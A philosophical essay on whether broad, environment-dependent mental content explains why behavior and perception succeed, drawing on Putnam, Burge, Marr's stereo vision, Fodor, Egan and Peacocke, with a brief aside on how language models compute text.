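# Broad Content as an Explanation of Successful and Reliable Behavior

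## Why behavior happens and why it succeeds

Beliefs, perceptions and the maps in animals' brains all represent something, which philosophers of mind call their content. Content is broad when it depends partly on the world outside the thinker, so that two creatures with identical insides could have thoughts about different things. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over whether broad content is useful to a science of the mind, and one defense is that it helps explain why behavior succeeds. The main proponents of this defense are the American philosopher Tyler Burge, the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke, and the teleosemanticists, who trace content to the functions that evolution, learning or design has given a system. They can allow that a purely internal account explains why a creature moves as it does, but they deny that it explains why the movement works or why a perception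 is accurate.

A rat in a maze walks up a corridor, turns left at the junction and finds food. We can ask both why it turned left and why it found food. Laboratories often run similar tasks. In *Loss of GABA co-transmission from cholinergic neurons impairs behaviors*, a study of brain chemistry in mice, experimenters trained about half of the animals to turn left for two sugar pellets and the other half to turn right, with four trials a day for a week.

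A physiologist could explain the rat's turn without mentioning the pellets at the end of the arm. Light reaches the rat's eyes and scent reaches its nose, receptors fire, activity spreads through the brain, and the muscles on one side of the body pull harder than those on the other. If the rat smells the pellets, the explanation includes the molecules in its nose but not where they came from. Explaining how the rat got into the habit of turning left, however, would involve the pellets it found there last week.

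But facts about the rat's insides, however detailed, won't explain why it found food. If an experimenter removes the pellets while the rat is still in the corridor, its brain does what it would have done anyway and the rat turns left, but it goes hungry. The same turn can also fail if the pellets stay put and the rat is moved. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze research, describes the psychologist Edward Tolman's cross-shaped maze, where rats could start from either of two opposite arms. A left turn takes a rat from the south arm into the west arm, and a rat from the north arm into the east arm. In *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy*, experimenters trained rats from one end of such a maze and then released them from the other to find out how the rats had been solving it. A rat that has learned only a turn will make the same turn again and walk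 away from the place where it has always eaten.

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. The rat's left turn is one explanandum and its getting the food is another, and someone can explain the turn completely without explaining why the rat got the food.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a book on how brain states come to be about anything, uses the example of the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain in which cells fire according to where the animal is. The firing pattern is a vehicle, a physical state that carries content. A researcher could record it with electrodes without knowing what it represents. Its content is what it represents, for instance that the rat is in the south arm. The content determines when the state is correct, so this one is correct if the rat is in the south arm and mistaken if it is anywhere else. Shea observes that if the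 firing misrepresents the rat's position, the rat will set off in the wrong direction and miss the food. Psychologists routinely explain behavior this way, citing correct representation when it succeeds and misrepresentation when it fails.

A state is accurate when what it represents matches how things are. Behavior is practically successful when it achieves an outcome that counts as a goal or function of the animal, here eating the pellets. Accuracy and success usually occur together, but a rat that represents its location accurately may find that somebody has emptied the arm, and a rat that is wrong about both its own location and the food's may still reach the pellets because its errors cancel out. Burge emphasizes this difference, and in an interview (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*) he described the job of a perceptual state as "to get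 something right, not to get something done". On his view, explaining how animals manage to eat, mate and navigate does not explain how they manage to see correctly.

Reliability is accuracy or practical success over a range of cases. A rat could find one meal by luck, but the experimenters in the melamine study trained each rat until it made six correct choices in a row, which would rarely happen by luck.

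### Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged the assumption that what a creature thinks depends only on what goes on inside it. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is like Earth in nearly every respect. The liquid that its people call "water" quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have told the liquids apart, a man named Oscar lives on Earth, and a duplicate with the same feelings and interior monologue lives on Twin Earth. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H2O, and when his duplicate says "water" he is talking about XYZ. Because nothing inside the two men accounts for this difference, Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head" and that what is inside the men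 cannot be all that determines what their words refer to.

The Twin Earth story has a flaw, because human bodies consist largely of water and a planet without water could not contain an exact duplicate of Oscar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Putnam's other examples avoid this problem, including one that works just as well, in which the pots and pans that everybody on Twin Earth calls "aluminum" are made of molybdenum and only a metallurgist could tell.

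Putnam was writing about words, and others, including Burge, extended his point to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, while his duplicate, who has never come across water, has no beliefs about it. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) added a case in which the difference lies in how other people use a word. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the same man, unchanged inside, lived in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, he would have a different belief, and it might be true.

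These cases illustrate the distinction between broad and narrow content, which is central to the dispute. Broad content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history, so internal duplicates can differ in it. Narrow content depends only on the system's internal make-up, so internal duplicates must share it. The definition of broad content includes history because a change of surroundings does not immediately change what a person is thinking about. If Oscar were flown to Twin Earth overnight, he would wake up still thinking about water and would mistake XYZ for it.

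Oscar and his duplicate might share a description, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid around here", which picks out H2O in one place and XYZ in the other. But "liquid" may itself have broad content, and so may any words that replace it. The rat example avoids this problem about words. Still, if externalists are right, two rats that match cell for cell and were raised in identical mazes in London and Boston have the same firing patterns with different contents, because one pattern is about an arm of the London maze and the other is about an arm of the Boston maze.

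Individualism is the view that psychological explanation should classify states only by what lies inside the individual. Externalism denies individualism about content. Burge, who coined "individualism" for the view he was attacking, calls his own position anti-individualism.

Not everybody accepts Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. The philosopher Gabriel Segal points to the concepts of ghosts and of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Neither exists, so the world cannot help to fix what these concepts are about, yet the concepts explain the behavior of people who have them well, which raises the question of why the concept of water should work differently. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a more recent paper, argues that Putnam's verdict depends on essentialism, roughly the idea that a kind such as water has a fixed underlying nature, and that actual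 scientific classification does not support this idea. Still, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers denied anti-individualism by the early twenty-first century. A defender of broad content also needs Putnam to be right only about some of the states that psychologists care about, not about water in particular.

### From success to broad content

Even if ordinary thoughts have broad content, psychologists might still have reason not to explain anything with it. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, gave an influential argument in 1987 that they should not. People act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires. But what a thing can cause depends on how it is built, and to compare two things we have to put them in the same place. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a weight that would defeat most people on Earth,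 but that doesn't make the astronaut stronger. Oscar and his duplicate would likewise do the same things in the same kitchen, so the content that explains their behavior ought to be content they share, which is narrow content. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. But the worry behind his argument remains, because it is unclear what broad content explains if the broad difference between Oscar and his duplicate makes no difference to how their arms move.

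Those who defend broad content by way of success can grant Fodor a good deal here. Perhaps it adds nothing to an account of why Oscar's arm moves. But Oscar also gets a drink of water, the rat gets its pellets, and those are further things to explain. The argument has three steps:

1. Success, whether it is accuracy or practical success, is a relation between a system and its world.
2. To explain success, one therefore has to cite facts that relate the system to its world.
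3. Broad content supplies those facts.

Whether a behavior succeeds depends on its relation to the environment. If someone removes a rat's pellets without its knowledge, the rat can behave exactly as before and get no food. It is nearly as clear that an explanation of success must also take the environment into account. Burge told Muñoz-Suárez that explanations in purely neural terms "show nothing about how neural activity is related to the wider environment". Shea, following Peacocke, reasons that if what we want to explain involves relations to the environment, then properties that involve such relations are good candidates for explaining it, and broad content is such a property.

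The phrase "good candidates" needs to be modest because the third step in the list, from relational facts to broad content, is disputed. Shea notes that a spider swept away by a river is also interacting with its environment, yet no one would explain its journey by what the spider represents. Many facts relate the rat to its world without mentioning content: the pellets are in the west arm, the rat started from the south, and a left turn from the south leads west. Combined with the physiologist's account, these facts seem to explain how the rat got its meal. Shea calls this a factorized explanation. It links how the maze acts on the rat's senses, how the senses lead through the brain to the muscles, and how the resulting movements change the rat's location. He concedes that such an explanation is always available in principle. Some philosophers have demanded that content explain something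 that nothing else could, but Shea thinks this is too strong and requires only that content give a better explanation. Whether it does is easier to judge once we add numbers to the case.

The philosopher Frances Egan strengthens the objection in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991) with the example of two telephone answering machines that have identical wiring. One went to the singles market and answers "I love you. Please leave a message." The other went to the Isle of View Hotel, where the same sounds announce the hotel's name. A linguist would rightly classify the messages differently, but it doesn't follow that the machines differ internally or that an engineer should sort them into two types. Their settings explain why the messages differ. By the same reasoning, if Oscar asks for water and his duplicate asks for XYZ, one still has to show that a difference in their mental states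 explains this better than a difference in their planets does.

In a later paper, *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, Egan (1999) argues directly against Peacocke. She denies that explaining facts about an organism's relation to its environment requires states that must be classified by that relation. A visual system would compute the same mathematical function in any environment, but computing it amounts to seeing only in some. Egan still thinks theorists have to assign broad content to the system's states, because otherwise nobody could tell that the computation had anything to do with seeing depth. She and Peacocke disagree about whether broad content belongs to the nature of the explanatory states or is something the theorist adds in light of the surroundings. This is a smaller disagreement than the labels "individualist" and "externalist" suggest. It also leaves her opponents with the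 harder job, because they have to show that the rat's internal states, described without content, and the layout of the maze do not together fully explain why the rat succeeds.

### Language models

The two questions about the rat also apply to machines that answer questions in words. A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build an answer. The model computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that stay the same from one question to the next. A large model has billions of weights. The model's internal activity is the set of numbers this arithmetic produces along the way for a particular text. This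 activity is the nearest thing in a language model to the firing of cells in a rat's hippocampus, so a search for vehicles of content in the model would start there.

Training sets the weights. Engineers start with random numbers, run the model over an enormous quantity of text and compare its probabilities at each point with the token that came next. An automatic procedure then shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made that token more probable, and repeats this a very large number of times. In the next stage, called post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific review.

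We can explain why a model printed one token rather than another using only the text it received, its weights, the computation and the final token selection. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, this explains why the model printed "Canberra", but the answer is correct because Australia's government is based there.

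## Burge on explaining accurate vision

Burge's main example of a science that explains accuracy is the theory of vision that the British neuroscientist David Marr developed at MIT in the 1970s. Marr wanted to know how people tell the shapes and positions of things around them from the light that falls on their retinas. One part of the theory deals with stereo vision, the ability to judge distance from small differences between the two eyes' images. Working through its simple geometry with numbers makes Burge's argument easier to assess.

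### From two images to a distance

When someone holds up a finger and closes each eye in turn, the finger appears to jump sideways against the background. The jump gets bigger as the finger gets closer, so the size of the jump carries information about how far away the finger is.

To work out the distance, we can treat the eyes as two cameras that sit side by side and point straight ahead. Call the gap between them B, the distance from each lens to its image f (the focal length), and the depth of an object in front of them Z. Suppose the object lies a distance X to the right of the line along which the left camera points. By similar triangles, its image in the left camera falls fX/Z from the center. The right camera sits B further to the right, so the object is only X − B from that camera's line, and its image falls f(X − B)/Z from the center. The difference between the two positions is the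 disparity, and it equals fB/Z. Rearranging gives:

depth = focal length × eye separation / disparity

X has dropped out, so the depth depends only on the disparity. A human eye has a focal length of about 17 mm, and the two eyes are about 65 mm apart. Multiplying these gives 1,105, so a disparity of about 1.1 mm means the object is 1 m away, and half that disparity means it is 2 m away. Real eyes turn inward to look at nearby things, which complicates the formula but doesn't change the idea.

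To use the formula, the visual system must first determine which mark in the left image and which mark in the right image come from the same object. Vision scientists call this the matching problem. If a viewer looks at a row of four identical dots, any dot in the left image could go with any dot in the right image, which makes sixteen possible pairs. Four of these are correct, and the other twelve are "false targets". Putting a false target's disparity into the formula would give the wrong depth.

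The psychologist Béla Julesz had shown that people can match up the two images without first recognizing the objects in them. He made pairs of images out of random dots, so that either image alone looks like noise. When each eye sees one image of the pair, a pattern stands out in depth.

Marr solved the matching problem using two facts about the physical world, which he called natural constraints. A point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and matter comes in cohesive objects whose surfaces are generally smooth. Each fact justifies a rule for matching. The uniqueness rule allows an item in one image to match at most one item in the other. The continuity rule requires the disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere, with exceptions where one object ends and another begins. In a note to *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, a 1988 philosophy paper, Morton mentions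 a further rule that two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both, so a black dot can't match a white one.

Uniqueness leaves twenty-four ways to pair off all four dots. Only one of these gives every dot the same disparity, and in the others the disparity jumps by at least the width of a gap between dots. If the dots lie on a flat card facing the viewer, the pairing without jumps is correct.

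According to Morton, Marr's theory of stereo vision is essentially a proof that a match that obeys the rules is correct, as long as the images contain enough detail. Neighboring points on a smooth surface are at nearly the same depth, so their correct matches have nearly the same disparity. Wrong matches between random speckles would agree with their neighbors only by accident, and a whole patch of them almost never would.

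The condition about detail is needed because the visual system can match a repeating pattern wrongly. Suppose someone stands 1 m from wallpaper whose pattern repeats every 30 mm, so that the repeats are about 0.5 mm apart in each eye. If the visual system matches every motif with its neighbor instead of itself, the disparity is still the same everywhere and no motif has more than one match. But the disparity is about 1.6 mm or 0.6 mm instead of 1.1 mm, so the wall appears to be 0.7 m or 1.9 m away. People sometimes see patterned walls float forward or sink back in this way.

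### When light bends

The formula also assumes that light travels in straight lines. In a medium that bent light, an object 2 m away might produce a disparity of 1.1 mm instead of the 0.55 mm it would produce in air. A diving mask has a similar but milder effect. Light bends as it passes from water through the flat glass into air, so light from an object 2 m away reaches the eyes roughly as if the object were 1.5 m away.

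A viewer who has just arrived in the imaginary medium would match the dots correctly and do the same computation as before, but the result, 1 m, would be wrong. Since the computation is the same in both places, it can't by itself explain why the estimate is accurate in air. We also have to mention how light travels in air.

Marr built this kind of fact into his account of what a theory of vision should contain. He distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He called the study of the problem the computational level. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* quotes his phrase for its subject, "what is being computed and why".

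Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, describes Marr's example of a cash register. Addition is the right operation for the register because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the customer hands over the goods, and a purchase followed by a refund should come to zero. Similarly, stereo vision computes a match that obeys uniqueness and continuity because the world consists of cohesive, smooth objects. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, argues that this reason has an explanatory role of its own, because it shows why computing this function is a way of performing the visual task.

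### The argument from success

In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge argued that Marr's theory conflicts with individualism. Marr was trying to explain how people see accurately. He therefore decided what visual states represent partly by asking what normally causes them and what people can reliably detect.

One of Burge's examples comes from Marr's work on silhouettes, which Francescotti also describes. People often see a flat black outline as a solid object. Marr proposed that the visual system represents objects with "generalized cones", the shapes that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. He based his argument on facts about viewing, such as that points close together in the image are usually close together on the object. He proved that under such conditions a smooth object must be a generalized cone. If people lived among objects of a different sort, Marr would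 have had no reason to say that their visual systems represent cones.

Burge then added a thought experiment like Putnam's. Two perceivers are physically alike throughout their lives, and the same patterns of light strike their retinas, but they live in environments where different things normally cause those patterns. We can illustrate this with the light-bending medium. One perceiver lives in air and is in a certain brain state when an object is 1 m away. The other, whose ancestors have always lived in the medium, is in the same brain state when an object is 2 m away. If the state represented 1 m in both perceivers, the one in the medium and all its ancestors would be wrong about distance all their lives. A theory of how that creature sees accurately would have to interpret the state as representing 2 m. So the two creatures' states have different contents, and those contents are broad.

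Unlike the creature native to the medium, a visitor who arrived this morning is in a state that still represents 1 m because of the visitor's history. The visitor is mistaken, just as Oscar would be mistaken about XYZ after his overnight flight.

A weakness of the example is that the native would stop after 1 m when walking toward food 2 m away, because it has the same legs as its twin in air and sends them the same signals. To live successfully, it would also need a medium that doubled its stride. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, similarly objects that Burge gives no convincing examples, although Morton accepts that such cases are possible.

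Burge's own case avoids the problem with walking. A person usually sees small shadows of a certain size and occasionally mistakes a crack for one. In the other environment, the laws of optics are different, there are no such shadows, and cracks always cause the same retinal pattern. Burge says that a person there sees the cracks as cracks. Here the difference need not affect what anyone does.

Gabriel Segal replied that both people represent the same category, which includes cracks and shadows, so the content would be narrow. Egan also rejects Burge's argument, but she doesn't accept Segal's reply. The category would have to include everything that could normally cause the pattern in any environment, and she doesn't see what it would explain about later processing that a plain feature of the image wouldn't.

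The philosopher Patricia Kitcher read Marr much as Burge did. In a 1988 paper she argued that a theory of vision has to mention the environment both when it describes what the system represents and when it states the constraints. She concluded that Marr's project violates Fodor's rule of methodological solipsism. Under this rule, mental processes respond only to the form of representations, meaning the features that make a physical difference inside the head, and never to whether the representations are true or what they refer to. Fodor had even written that "there can't be a psychology of knowledge".

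### Morton's and Fodor's replies

Morton's 1988 paper distinguishes between explaining why visual rules succeed and describing how they operate. The continuity rule usually gives the right match because objects are cohesive and smooth. But the rule has no access to whether the match is right, and it operates in front of the wallpaper exactly as it does in front of a plain wall. Morton thinks that Burge and Kitcher are right about success but overlook that Marr's account of the processing is as solipsistic as Fodor wanted.

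Morton compares Burge with the American psychologist James Gibson, who thought that the light reaching the eyes already contains the information an animal needs. The title of an article about Gibson summed up this approach as "ask not what's inside your head, but what your head's inside of". Marr admired Gibson for asking how animals perceive the real world, but objected that he had not explained the difficult computation needed to pick information out of light. Morton worries that if we attend only to what makes vision succeed, we will also leave out this computation.

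Morton also argues that content has to stay the same when its normal cause is missing, because otherwise nobody could misperceive anything. Burge can agree. The visitor to the light-bending medium is mistaken only because the visitor's state still represents 1 m. But Burge denies that the content would be the same if the state's normal cause had always been different.

In the 1993 paper Morton concedes more, and puts the concession in the terms of computation theory. To say that a system computes a function, we need an interpretation, which assigns each physical state something that it represents. Let P(c) be the state that follows state c, and let I give the interpretation of each state. The system computes the function F if

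I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

Interpreting the system's next state gives the same result as applying the function to the interpretation of its present state. In the stereo example, c is a state that represents a disparity of 1.1 mm, and P(c) is the state that follows it. Both creatures go through the same physical steps, but a different theory is correct for each. For the creature in air, we interpret P(c) as 1 m, and the function is 1,105 divided by the disparity. For the native of the medium, we interpret P(c) as 2 m, and the function is 2,210 divided by the disparity.

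Morton accepts that differences in the environment can justify different theories in this way, provided we can reinterpret the states in the rest of the visual system to fit, so he judges Burge's argument sound on the face of it. However, he insists that within one theory the same physical state must always have the same content. Otherwise we could "explain" anyone's accurate vision by changing the interpretation whenever the person made a mistake. We could say, for instance, that the wallpaper viewer's state represented 0.7 m a minute ago and represents 1 m now.

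This gives Burge most of what he needs to explain accuracy. It doesn't help him explain what happens inside the visual system, but the argument from success didn't depend on that. Burge and Morton still disagree about the status of content. Burge takes it to be part of what makes a perceptual state the state it is, whereas Morton uses it to justify choosing one computational description of the system over another.

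In *Psychosemantics* (1987), which also contains his reply to Burge, Fodor argues that psychologists should classify states by what they can cause. Suppose we call every particle in the universe an H-particle while Fodor's dime lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor could then change the type of every particle by turning over the dime, but this would make no difference to what the particles do, so it would be absurd for physicists to classify them this way. He thinks that sorting twins' mental states by their surroundings is the same sort of mistake.

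Relations to the environment can still matter to science on this view. "Planet" is a relational term, since a planet has to orbit something, but orbiting affects what a body does. Fodor makes a similar point about Marr's constraints, saying that the environment in which vision evolved helps explain why people have the visual mechanisms they do, and even why those mechanisms exist. He therefore thinks explanations like Marr's are compatible with individualism as he defines it. But he admits that, like all explanations that appeal to what something is for, they are "ipso facto nonsolipsistic".

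Fodor agrees that we can't explain why vision works without mentioning the world outside the viewer, but he doesn't concede that the twins' states have different contents. If natural selection favored animals that matched images by the continuity rule because the objects around them were cohesive, we can explain why their descendants see well without classifying anyone's brain states by what they represent.

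Morton objects that Fodor leaves the theory of vision with two ways of classifying states, one that ignores content to explain the visual system's behavior and one that includes it to explain the system's reliability. Morton finds this unnecessary, but it is less awkward than he suggests, since the two classifications are used to explain different things.

Francescotti raises a more serious difficulty for Burge, which is that a theory can mention the environment without classifying mental states by it. A psychologist who identifies mental states with brain states still has to explain why people see well in daylight and badly in the dark, or why stimulating their visual cortex with electrodes makes them see things that aren't there. Francescotti imagines psychologists who believe that the brain alone determines content and who study an unfamiliar species using Marr's methods. They would work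 out what the animals represent by observing which features of the environment they detect reliably. They would treat these observations as evidence of the content but not as part of what determines it. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, similarly treats assumptions about the normal environment as something theorists add to a computational theory to explain success.

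Burge could answer that Marr's methods assume that perceivers usually get things right, so a duplicate elsewhere must have different contents. Francescotti replies that Marr assumes this only about typical humans, and that one badly placed human could be wrong most of the time. This reply works for the visitor to the light-bending medium, but not for the native. The native is typical of its species, and psychologists who studied it by Marr's methods would conclude that the state represents 2 m. Francescotti's psychologists would have to say that the whole species had always been wrong about distance, or find a content that the species shared with people in air. They could do either, but only by departing from Marr's practice, which Burge's argument relies on.

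Whether an explanation of vision needs broad content depends on what we are trying to explain. To explain why the viewer's state is accurate, we need to know how light travels, where the object is, and that the state represents a distance of 1 m. We don't need to know what the state represents if we are explaining only how the viewer came to be in it when an object was 1 m away.

### Constancy as evidence

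Burge later extended the argument from Marr's theory to perceptual psychology as a whole. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that psychologists have discovered a real difference in nature between perceiving and merely registering information. An amoeba responds to light, and its states correlate with the light around it, but biologists can explain everything it does without asking whether those states are accurate. The first stages of human vision also merely register information. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge says that these early states have the function of correlating with features of the environment but lack accuracy conditions, the conditions under which a state would be accurate.

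Burge uses perceptual constancies to tell where perception begins. A constancy is a capacity to represent something as the same despite large changes in the stimulation it causes. In size constancy, for example, a mug 100 mm tall makes a retinal image 3.4 mm tall from half a meter away and 1.7 mm tall from a meter away, but it doesn't look as if it has shrunk. A toy mug 50 mm tall also makes a 1.7 mm image from half a meter away, and it looks small. The retinal image alone isn't enough to determine which mug is there, but the image and the distance together are. For the mug a meter away, the height is 1.7 × 1,000 / 17 = 100 mm, where 17 mm is the approximate distance from the eye's optical center to the retina.

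If we classified the viewer's states by retinal stimulation, we would group the toy with the real mug at a meter and separate two views of the same mug. Grouping the states by the size they represent puts together the ones that psychologists need to explain together, and it also allows for error. In an Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint, a person in one corner looks like a giant because the visual system gets the distance wrong. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

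In the 2014 interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez also discussed whether explanations in terms of biological function or information could replace explanations in terms of content. Burge thought the proposed replacements were too unspecific to capture how states that can be accurate or inaccurate come about. He returned to perception in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022). *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived* (Burge and Burge 2022), which he wrote with his son Johannes, a vision scientist, describes vision science since the late 1800s as the study of how computations turn the retinal image into percepts of the three-dimensional environment.

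### Can psychologists do without contents?

Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, accept that philosophers should look to psychology to find out what perception is, but deny that psychology supports Burge. The opponents of Burge they have in mind think that seeing a mug is simply standing in a certain relation to it, with no accurate or inaccurate content involved.

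They concede that Burge's approach has some appeal. The light that a surface reflects depends on both how pale the surface is and how brightly it is lit, and the same amount of light can look like any shade from white to black, depending on the surroundings. The psychologist Alan Gilchrist and colleagues proposed that the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white. This rule explains why people usually see shades correctly and why they experience particular illusions. It is natural to describe the rule as an assumption that can be true or false and that leads to a visual state that can be accurate or inaccurate.

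But Ganson and colleagues argue that constancies don't mark out the cases where psychologists need content. The fruit fly turns to follow movement in its surroundings. When it turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes in the opposite direction, and if it treated that as real movement it would turn back. It can avoid this by taking account of the signals it sends to its own muscles. This is a kind of constancy, since the fly treats the scene as still while its image moves. Yet the fly has no gap in its information to fill with assumptions, and Burge describes similar cases as computation without representation. Ganson and colleagues think he has no good reason to exclude them.

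Ganson and colleagues also discuss convergence, the inward turn of the eyes toward whatever a person is looking at. For someone whose eyes are 65 mm apart, the two lines of sight meet at an angle of about 3.7 degrees when the object is 1 m away and about 1.9 degrees when it is 2 m away. The distance between the eyes and the directions they point determine where the lines meet. Burge treats judging distance by convergence as one of the simplest constancies, but according to Ganson and colleagues, it is not a constancy as psychologists use the word, and it requires no assumptions about the world.

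The light-bending medium casts doubt on the second half of this claim. In the medium, a person looking at an object 2 m away would converge the eyes by 3.7 degrees, so the lines of sight would meet at 1 m. Geometry gives the point where the lines meet, but the object is at that point only if light travels straight. Seeing an object's distance by convergence therefore depends on a regularity in the environment, even if it is so general that psychologists seldom list it among their constraints.

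Ganson and colleagues' most general objection is that the content of a perceptual state may not help explain behavior. The bacterium *E. coli* swims toward places with a suitable temperature. Its receptors respond to warmth and set off chemical reactions that change its direction. If the environment changed so that the same receptor states indicated something else, the bacterium would still respond in the same way, so what its states indicate makes no difference to what it does. They contrast this with an example based on the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a rat learns that white walls lead to treats and would stop following white walls if the treats stopped. They then point out that a perceptual state may trigger an inflexible instinct in an animal. However much constancy went into producing the state, the animal would respond in the same way whatever the state represented.

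This is a good objection to using content to explain why the animal moves, but it doesn't show that content contributes nothing to explaining why the animal sees accurately. Ganson and colleagues could respond that psychologists explain how animals tell things apart, such as near from far or light from dark, and don't need the notion of accuracy to do so.

But a perceiver can tell things apart and still see them inaccurately. The newcomer to the light-bending medium takes every object to be at half its real distance, and so would always be right about which of two objects is nearer but wrong about how far away either one is. To describe this mistake, we have to say what distance the visual state represents. The alternative is to describe it by its practical effects, such as reaching for a cup and stopping short, which makes it a failure of action rather than of vision.

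## Peacocke on explaining how action relates to the world

Christopher Peacocke's defense of broad content begins with how actions relate to the world, whereas Burge's begins with the accuracy of perception. In a 1993 paper about explanations that cite externalist states, meaning states with broad content, Peacocke claims that these states explain relational properties of bodily movements. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, describes the idea as using content to explain "relational or intentional properties of events". An event's relational properties are the ones it has because of how it relates to something else. The straightening of an elbow is a bare bodily movement, but whether the hand moves toward a cup or stops short of it also depends on where the cup is.

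Suppose Anna is sitting at a long table and reaches for an apple. The apple is 40 cm in front of her shoulder and 30 cm to its right, so her hand travels 50 cm, about 37 degrees to the right. If the apple had been 60 cm further to the left, she would have reached 37 degrees to the left. If the apple had stayed put and she had been sitting 60 cm further to the right, she would have made the same leftward movement, but her hand would have landed where it actually did. Her movement and the place her hand reaches can therefore vary independently. As with the rat's left turn, explaining the movement of her arm doesn't explain why her hand went to that spot on the table.

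Anna reached where she did because she saw where the apple was. This explanation supports a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. If the apple had been somewhere else, Anna would have reached there instead. Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, argues that only explanations that involve content can support counterfactuals about content. Such counterfactuals also distinguish a guided reach from a habit, such as that of a rat that has learned only to make a particular turn and makes it wherever the food is.

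Suppose Anna has a duplicate at an identical table in another town. The two women make the same movement but reach for different apples. Nothing they share can explain why Anna reached for the apple on her table rather than the one on her duplicate's, but a state with broad content could, because it can be about that particular apple.

Peacocke's principle is easy to accept if it means only that we can't explain a relation without mentioning both things it relates. But his conclusion about broad content requires the stronger claim that we classify the states inside Anna by their relations to the world. Egan's example of two answering machines with identical wiring and different messages suggests that this claim doesn't follow from the weaker one. Peacocke argues for the stronger claim by considering computation.

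### What a computation can explain

Many cognitive scientists describe seeing and thinking as computation. What Peacocke calls the non-semantic view follows Fodor's methodological solipsism and holds that a computation responds only to the form of representations. In his 1994 paper *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Peacocke argues that this view prevents psychologists from explaining what they set out to explain.

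Psychologists want to know how Anna comes to see the apple as half a meter away. On the non-semantic view, a procedure takes her visual system from one state to another and explains the second state's form. But the second state's content, that the apple is half a meter away, isn't part of its form. So a theory that explains only non-semantic properties doesn't explain why Anna's state has that content. Egan quotes Peacocke's description of this problem as a "massive mismatch between means and ends".

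Peacocke's solution is content-involving computation, in which a system computes the content of one state from the contents of earlier ones. In the simplified geometry of stereo vision, for example, a disparity of 2.2 mm corresponds to a distance of about half a meter. A non-semantic theory describes a step between states identified by their form, while a content-involving theory describes a step from a disparity of 2.2 mm to a distance of half a meter, and that distance is what the psychologists were asking about. If Burge is right that the content of such states is broad, then the computation is broad too.

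In the 1999 paper Peacocke extends the argument to Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that mathematicians use to define what can be computed. He argues that a purely formal description of such a machine doesn't determine content. Suppose a machine adds one stroke to the end of a row of strokes. If a row of n strokes stands for the number n, the machine adds one, turning 3 into 4. If the row stands for 2 to the power n, the same machine doubles, turning 8 into 16. The fact that it added a stroke doesn't explain how it doubled 8 unless we also know what the strokes stand for. This fits Peacocke's claim that only content-involving explanations can answer certain "how" questions.

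Egan complains that Peacocke never makes the idea of a content-involving algorithm precise. In his 1994 paper, he promises a general account of what is distinctive about such computation, but she finds instead a defense of the claim that externally classified states need externally classified explainers, and an argument that content-involving explanations can't be reduced to neurophysiology. A further difficulty is that, as Morton's equation for interpretation makes clear, whenever an interpretation fits a system, the formal description and the content description are both true of the same process. When Anna's visual system steps from one form to another, it also steps from a disparity to a distance. Peacocke therefore has to show that the content description is part of the computational explanation and not just a translation of the formal one.

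### Egan's reply

Egan thinks the non-semantic view can explain states with content, and so doesn't need replacing. On her account, a computational theory identifies a state by its role in a formal calculation, and the theorist then gives the state a content by interpreting it. We treat a device as an adding machine by matching its states with numbers, and as a visual system by matching them with visible properties of the surroundings. The match must be fairly direct. We could assign numbers to a wall's states so that the wall counted as adding, but we would have to work out the sums ourselves to do so.

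Egan considers an environment much like the light-bending medium, where a device for getting depth from disparity would not compute depth. She still counts it as the same computational mechanism because it performs the same mathematical operation.

The interpretation matters because psychologists begin by asking how people see depth when the images in their eyes are flat, and a list of formal operations wouldn't answer this. To show that the calculation amounts to seeing, we have to add that certain states vary with the depth and slant of surfaces in the system's normal environment. In a later reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen, Egan calls this use of content an "explanatory gloss", which connects a scientific theory to the everyday questions that prompted it.

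Egan, like Peacocke, expects these contents to be broad, because the questions are about a particular environment and answering them takes contents tied to that environment. She even accepts talk of a system "computing" contents, provided we recognize that this is a loose way of speaking.

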